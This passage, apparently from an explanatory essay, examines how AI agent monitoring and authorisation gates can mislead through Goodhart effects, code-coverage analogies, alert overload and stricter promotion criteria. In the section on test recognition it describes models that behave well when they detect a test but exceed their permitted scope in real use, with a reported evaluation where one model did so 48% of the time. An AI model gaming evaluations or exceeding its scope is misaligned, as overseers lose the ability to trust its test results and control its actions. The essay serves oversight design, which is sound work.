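| Causal | The person in charge acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal | The manager relabels a serious incident as minor |
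| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Staff who get a bonus for clean months stop reporting incidents |

The regressional kind can happen without bad faith or mistakes, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no imperfect measure can avoid it. The shop can reduce it by testing the chosen agent again on fresh cases, since luck in the first test won't carry over to the second.

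Pursuing a measure too far can also do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how common very large gaps are. If these are common enough, raising the score can make the result worse.

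The shop could harm itself in a simpler way, by moving staff from alerts to coverage work. Suppose the monitor reads 99% of unwanted actions and detects 80% of those, and staff respond in time to 90% of the detections. The shop then stops 71% of unwanted actions. If it raises coverage to 99.9% but timely responses fall to 60%, it stops only 48%, even though it has made progress by the manager's criterion.

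### What software testers found about coverage

Software engineers have long used a similar measure called code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that its tests run. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, created 31,000 test suites (sets of tests) for five large Java programs. They used a tool to introduce small faults into each program and counted how many each suite detected.

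Test suites with higher coverage usually detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. For the program Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero, but for Apache POI it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 on one measure. Stricter definitions of coverage made little difference.

The study measured detection in two ways. The first was the share of all faults that a test suite detected, which is like a monitor's coverage of unwanted actions multiplied by its recall. The second was the share detected among faults in code that the suite ran, which is like recall alone. Once suite size was fixed, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the first measure and a low correlation with the second. Similarly, a shop that extends its monitoring will check more bad refunds, but it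 shouldn't assume that the monitor will recognise them. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find untested code, and warn against making it a target.

Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers shouldn't hold suite size fixed in this kind of analysis. Coverage and size rise together, so fixing one removes much of the variation in the other and automatically weakens the correlation. Developers also write tests for a purpose, such as checking a new feature or running code that no test has reached, rather than picking a set number at random.

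Researchers therefore still dispute how well code coverage predicts fault detection. Regardless, a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault, just as a monitor can read a harmful action without identifying it as harmful.

### When a model recognises the test

Recent frontier models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave better when they recognize a test. A good test result is therefore weak evidence for opening a gate, though a bad one is still a strong reason to keep it closed.

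Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but exceeds its permitted scope in 1% of other sessions. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the 0.2% estimate but wouldn't bring it closer to 1%.

OpenAI built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident to test whether models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The score alone doesn't show whether Astra is better at staying within its limits or recognised a situation like the one that made the news in July.

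A developer can reduce the problem by making tests harder to tell from real work, as Williams and colleagues did when they simulated employees' coding sessions. It can also compare how often an agent exceeds its scope in tests and in monitored use. If the agent does so in none of 1,000 tests but in ten of 1,000 real sessions, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the test results should no longer count towards the gate.

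### Too many logs and too few reviewers

Reading everything closely would solve some of these problems, but it is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers. Keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical, and the records are spread among companies that don't share them. Reviewing old logs is expensive too. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI's search of past activity for unauthorised access reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day.

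Automated monitoring can be made to use much less computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and running the heavier analysis only on what that check flagged. OpenAI still estimates an overhead of about 20% for monitoring its agents.

People's time is harder to save. If the shop's monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of 100,000 weekly actions, staff will have about 500 false alarms to review. At six minutes each, these would take 50 hours a week. If ten actions are harmful and the monitor flags eight of them, staff will see more than 60 false alarms for each real one. Srikumar and Nguyen note that cybersecurity teams already routinely miss critical signals among thousands of daily alerts.

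An agent can reduce the load on people by asking for help only when it needs to. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes measuring escalation recall, which is how often the agent asks before acting in cases that need a person. An agent could get perfect recall by asking about everything, so the paper also measures unnecessary escalations and the seconds of human time spent on each authorised action.

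Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes work more heavily. Suppose 10,000 of the shop's 100,000 weekly actions are payments and the rest are lookups and messages. If the monitor reads every payment and a random 5% of the rest, it reads 14,500 actions. This is probably a better use of the money than reading them all, but coverage by action falls to 14.5%, so the shop would fail the manager's 99% criterion. A single coverage target for all actions therefore discourages the shop from concentrating its monitoring on payments.

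### A stricter criterion and its cost

The table replaces the manager's criterion with seven conditions, one for each gap.

| Gap | Stricter condition | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Routes left out | The monitor reads every payment in the bank's records and a random 5% of other actions; an unlisted route counts as unmonitored | Connecting the old payment system or closing it |
| Unread logs | A person responds to every serious alert within 30 minutes, and staff stop 29 out of 29 planted bad refunds | More than four full-time staff to cover all 168 hours of the week, or no automatic payments at night |
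| Relabelled severity | Two people who don't know the gate's deadline rate each incident by what it could have done | More serious incidents on the record, and more restarts |
| A quiet month | No serious incident in 60,000 consecutive payments, counted from a date set beforehand and including a busy sale | At least six weeks, and longer if no sale is due |
| An older model's record | The count restarts when the model, its instructions or its tools change | Slower updates |
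| Standing waivers | Each waiver ends after 14 days, and waived actions count as unmonitored | Some teams have to stop using agents until they fix a problem |
| A rewritten rule | A change doesn't apply to a pending decision, and the shop reports results under both versions | A flawed rule stays in force longer |

Two of the numbers come from the earlier formulas for clean records. Stopping 29 of 29 planted refunds shows, with 95% confidence, that staff stop at least 90% of refunds like those. After 60,000 clean payments, the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents is 1 in 20,000 if the shop detects every incident, and about 1 in 18,000 if it detects 90% of them.

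Counting payments instead of days follows a rule in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which bases promotion on blocks of a fixed number of outputs. A block takes longer to fill in a slow month. The blocks don't overlap, so an agent can't use the same good run twice.

Restarting the count could be the most burdensome condition, because a shop that updates its agents every month would never complete six weeks. It could keep the old version in service while the new one builds a record under prior approval, but if each version handles half of the payments, the new one will need 12 weeks.

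*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* offers a less strict rule, under which old evidence still counts where it applies to the new version. For instance, a test of how well the agent reads invoices might still count after a change to its payment tool, but it wouldn't show that the agent could safely send money alone. The scheme also allows demotion to be faster than promotion, which makes misjudging old evidence less harmful.

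The full set of conditions may be too much for a £200 refund limit. A cap on total refunds per order and per day would be cheaper and would limit the loss even when the monitor fails. The shop should require the full set only for decisions where no hard limit can contain the damage, such as giving an agent access to customers' private data.

### False confidence and unmeasured judgement

Some critics object that measured gates create false confidence, because managers stop worrying when they see a good score, even though it covers only the failures someone thought to measure. After OpenAI described how it had dealt with its long-running model, Mowshowitz warned on his blog thezvi that a company which keeps patching the latest visible problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch improves results on known failures but may leave the underlying cause in place.

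METR's October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report supports this concern. According to Diario TI, the review concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because the safeguards were strong. A company in that position could go many months without an incident and credit its monitors, but that record would no longer be reassuring once a more capable model arrived.

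The usual reply is that judgement without measurement is even harder to check. ExxonMobil's reviewers may have chosen the right level for each of their two systems, but they published nothing that outsiders could use to prove them wrong. OpenAI's coverage figure was a misleading guide to its overall risk, but the company had stated what the figure covered, so outsiders could later see that evaluations were missing.

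The critics are right that a pass can prove little, but removing the numbers wouldn't make managers more cautious, and it would give everyone else less to challenge. A better approach is to let a failed criterion close the gate automatically, while a pass only allows a person to consider opening it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* similarly treats its promotion requirements as necessary conditions.

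A gate's reviewers may start approving by habit, so the company should audit them too. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes that the system stop granting the kind of autonomy they were approving if, for a quarter, they approve within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing.
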